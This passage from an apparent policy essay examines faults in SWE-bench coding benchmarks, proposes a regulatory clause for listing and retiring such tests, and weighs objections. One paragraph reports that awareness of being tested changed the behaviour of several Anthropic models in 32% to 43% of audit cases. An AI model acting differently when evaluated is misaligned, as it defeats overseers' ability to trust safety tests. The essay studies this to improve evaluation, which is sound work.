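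SWE-Bench Pro shows what happens when a benchmark has no owner who must respond to reported faults. The day after OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, a forum post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared. The poster had audited 100 random tasks and found many tests that barely checked the required function. One test required a wrong answer because the original programmers had made a mistake and corrected it only later. A commenter who had audited the full set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable and said a report to the benchmark's repository had gone unanswered. By October there were two repaired editions, one by Dan and colleagues and another called SWE-Bench Pro Verified, and no body had the authority to decide which one is official.

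An owner can also choose badly. The CAIS dashboard switched from Verified to Pro because Pro was harder, but difficulty is weak evidence that the scoring is right. In Europe, a changing list would meet the same objection as an undated reference, because it could alter a harmonised standard after the Commission had reviewed it. The simplest answer is for a public authority to own the list, though it would need staff who can follow the research.

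### Private and regularly renewed tests

Secret or new tasks address contamination directly. After criticising SWE-bench's public tasks, OpenAI pointed to GDPval, where experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers do the grading. OpenAI acknowledged that this takes a lot of resources. Other teams collect new public tasks. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes how SWE-bench-Live uses an automated process to add recent software problems.

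An early attempt shows how much a new test set can change the result. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined an agent based on GPT-4 that had solved 12.47% of the original SWE-bench. Its score fell to 3.97% when they excluded tasks that gave away the answer or had weak tests. On new tasks dating from after the model's training, it solved 0.55%. Some of that last drop may come from harder tasks, so anyone comparing scores across editions should first check whether the difficulty changed. Any filing that cites a renewed test should state the edition.

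Keeping tasks private may help less than people expect. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private. Private tasks can still become too easy, and outsiders cannot check them for faults. An owner could make outside checks easier by publishing each batch of tasks after replacing it, so that researchers could audit the old batch while companies took the new one.

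### One clause rewritten

A typical clause might read, "The provider shall report the model's score on benchmark X." The version below combines several of the designs and uses invented numbers.

1. **Claim.** The provider shall show what share of faults in unfamiliar software the model can repair without help.
2. **Validity check.** The provider may use any test on the authority's list. Before listing a test, the authority shall have independent engineers review 100 tasks chosen at random, and shall reject the test if five or more are faulty. A task is faulty if its scoring rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one, or if its text gives the answer away.
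3. **Memory check.** The provider shall report the score with and without tasks that the model appears to remember.
4. **Trigger and owner.** The authority shall remove a test within 60 days of receiving published evidence that at least 5% of its tasks are faulty. It may list a repaired edition.
5. **Transition.** For six months after removal, the provider may still rely on the old score, marked as withdrawn. After that the score does not count.
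6. **No test left.** If the list is empty, the provider shall say so and file the best evidence it has.

The duty in the first point still applies if any test becomes unusable. Under the original clause, a provider whose benchmark had failed could comply only by filing a meaningless number.

For the memory check, a provider could adapt the experiment in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026). Experts split each task description into pieces, from vague to specific, and reveal them to the model one round at a time without showing it any code. They record whether the model can name the affected files, describe the logic of the repair or reproduce lines of the solution. If a model reproduces the solution after one vague hint, the solution was almost certainly in its training data.

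A sample of 100 tasks is enough to detect a bad benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are faulty, as OpenAI estimated for Pro, the chance of finding fewer than five is far below one in a million. A good benchmark with 2% faulty tasks would be rejected about one time in twenty, and its makers could then repair it and apply again. These figures hold only if reviewers recognise the faults in the tasks they check. Three engineers had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but many faults were found only after models produced solutions the reviewers had not thought of.

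### When the authority would have acted

Suppose the authority had listed Verified when it was released in August 2024. The table shows when each piece of evidence would have forced its removal if that piece had been the first to reach the threshold.

| Evidence | Published | Faulty tasks out of 500 | Removal by | Score stops counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | October 2024 | 62 (12.4%) | December 2024 | June 2025 |
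| *UTBoost* (2025) | June 2025 | 26 (5.2%) | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | 82 (16.4%) | April 2026 | October 2026 |

Two months after the release, Aleithan and colleagues had found 37 tasks that gave away the solution and another 25 whose tests had passed wrong or incomplete fixes. The first row alone would have required the authority to remove Verified by December 2024, 14 months before OpenAI advised against using it.

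The definition of a fault matters as much as the threshold. A developer could argue that real bug reports sometimes suggest a fix, so those 37 tasks are realistic. Excluding them leaves 25 tasks, exactly the 5% threshold. If there had been one fewer, Verified would have stayed on the list until *UTBoost*, which used a language model to write stricter tests, identified 26 tasks with inadequate tests. With a threshold of 10%, the same argument could have delayed removal by 16 months, until OpenAI's audit.

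A rule that counts faulty tasks would also have missed some good evidence. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on solutions that Verified had accepted, and 7.8% failed. Combining this result with a manual review of other suspicious solutions, they estimated in March 2025 that weak tests raised scores by 6.2 percentage points. A second trigger, for errors that move scores by five points or more, would have covered this finding.

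Removing Verified in 2024 may have been unwise. The best systems were then solving about 45% of the tasks, so it still separated strong models from weak ones, and there was no obviously better test. This is why repaired editions should be allowed. Deleting the 62 tasks would have left 438, and the margin of error on a score of 80% would have grown only from 3.5 to 3.7 points.

The validity check matters most for the replacement. San Joaquin and colleagues include a partly fictional retirement notice for the original SWE-bench, dated May 2025, that recommends Verified as the alternative. By then Aleithan and colleagues had reported the same kinds of fault in Verified. Pro would almost certainly have failed the check in February 2026, so firms would have avoided adopting it in spring and dropping it in July.

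A behavioural safety test could have a clause of the same form. The validity check might be whether the test catches a model that researchers have given a bad trait, and the trigger might be the share of cases in which awareness of the test affects the model's behaviour. A limit of 25% would have ruled out Anthropic's automated audits as sufficient evidence for Mythos 5.2 and the three earlier models, whose figures ran from 32% to 43%. Under the last point of the clause, the company would then have to state that it had no valid test for the claim. A regulator would know what was missing, although the model would be no safer.

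### The case against retiring tests

Frequent retirement breaks up long series of results, and no rule can avoid that entirely. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend a permanent identifier for each version, so that nobody accidentally compares scores from different versions. Firms can also use the six-month transition to link the old and new series by running both tests on the same models, except for old models that nobody can run any more.

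Providers would also have less legal certainty than under a fixed standard. They would know what claim they have to support and how much notice they would get, but not which test they would be using in two years. Six months' notice may be reasonable for software that a company updates every few weeks but too short for a medical device. The notice period should depend on how long retesting takes and how much harm the faulty test could let through. A provider that relied on a listed test in good faith should not be penalised for using it before it was removed from the list.

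The 5% threshold limits the authority's discretion, but the dispute over leaked solutions shows how much it must still decide by judgment. San Joaquin and colleagues propose an appeals process with a contact person, a deadline and a board of independent experts, and they would let benchmark makers request partial rather than full retirement. Companies could use appeals to delay a removal, so it should normally stand while the board considers the appeal.

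Small firms cannot audit benchmarks, and this clause would not require them to. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each. At an assumed 100 euros an hour, reviewing 100 tasks would cost about 20,000 euros. That is a lot for a company with ten employees, but it is a small expense for an authority whose list serves hundreds of firms. The memory check is harder, because a small firm often builds on another company's model and knows nothing about its training data. The rule could let the firm reuse the results of the company that trained the model.

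Developers might also use retirement to get rid of tests that embarrass them. When OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro in July 2026, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) noted that xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI, and quoted internet users who accused the company of changing the exam because it could not bear to lose. Although the timing does look convenient, the test was broken whatever OpenAI's motives were. Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro weeks earlier, the forum audit dated from February, and Dan and colleagues later repaired or discarded two-thirds of the tasks.

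A public list makes motives less important, because the authority applies the same threshold whoever is ahead. The authority still has to check the evidence itself, because a company could also submit exaggerated complaints about a test on which a rival does well. Even honest complaints are often mistaken. Of the 200 tasks that automated audits flagged in Pro, the engineers found that 45 had been flagged wrongly.
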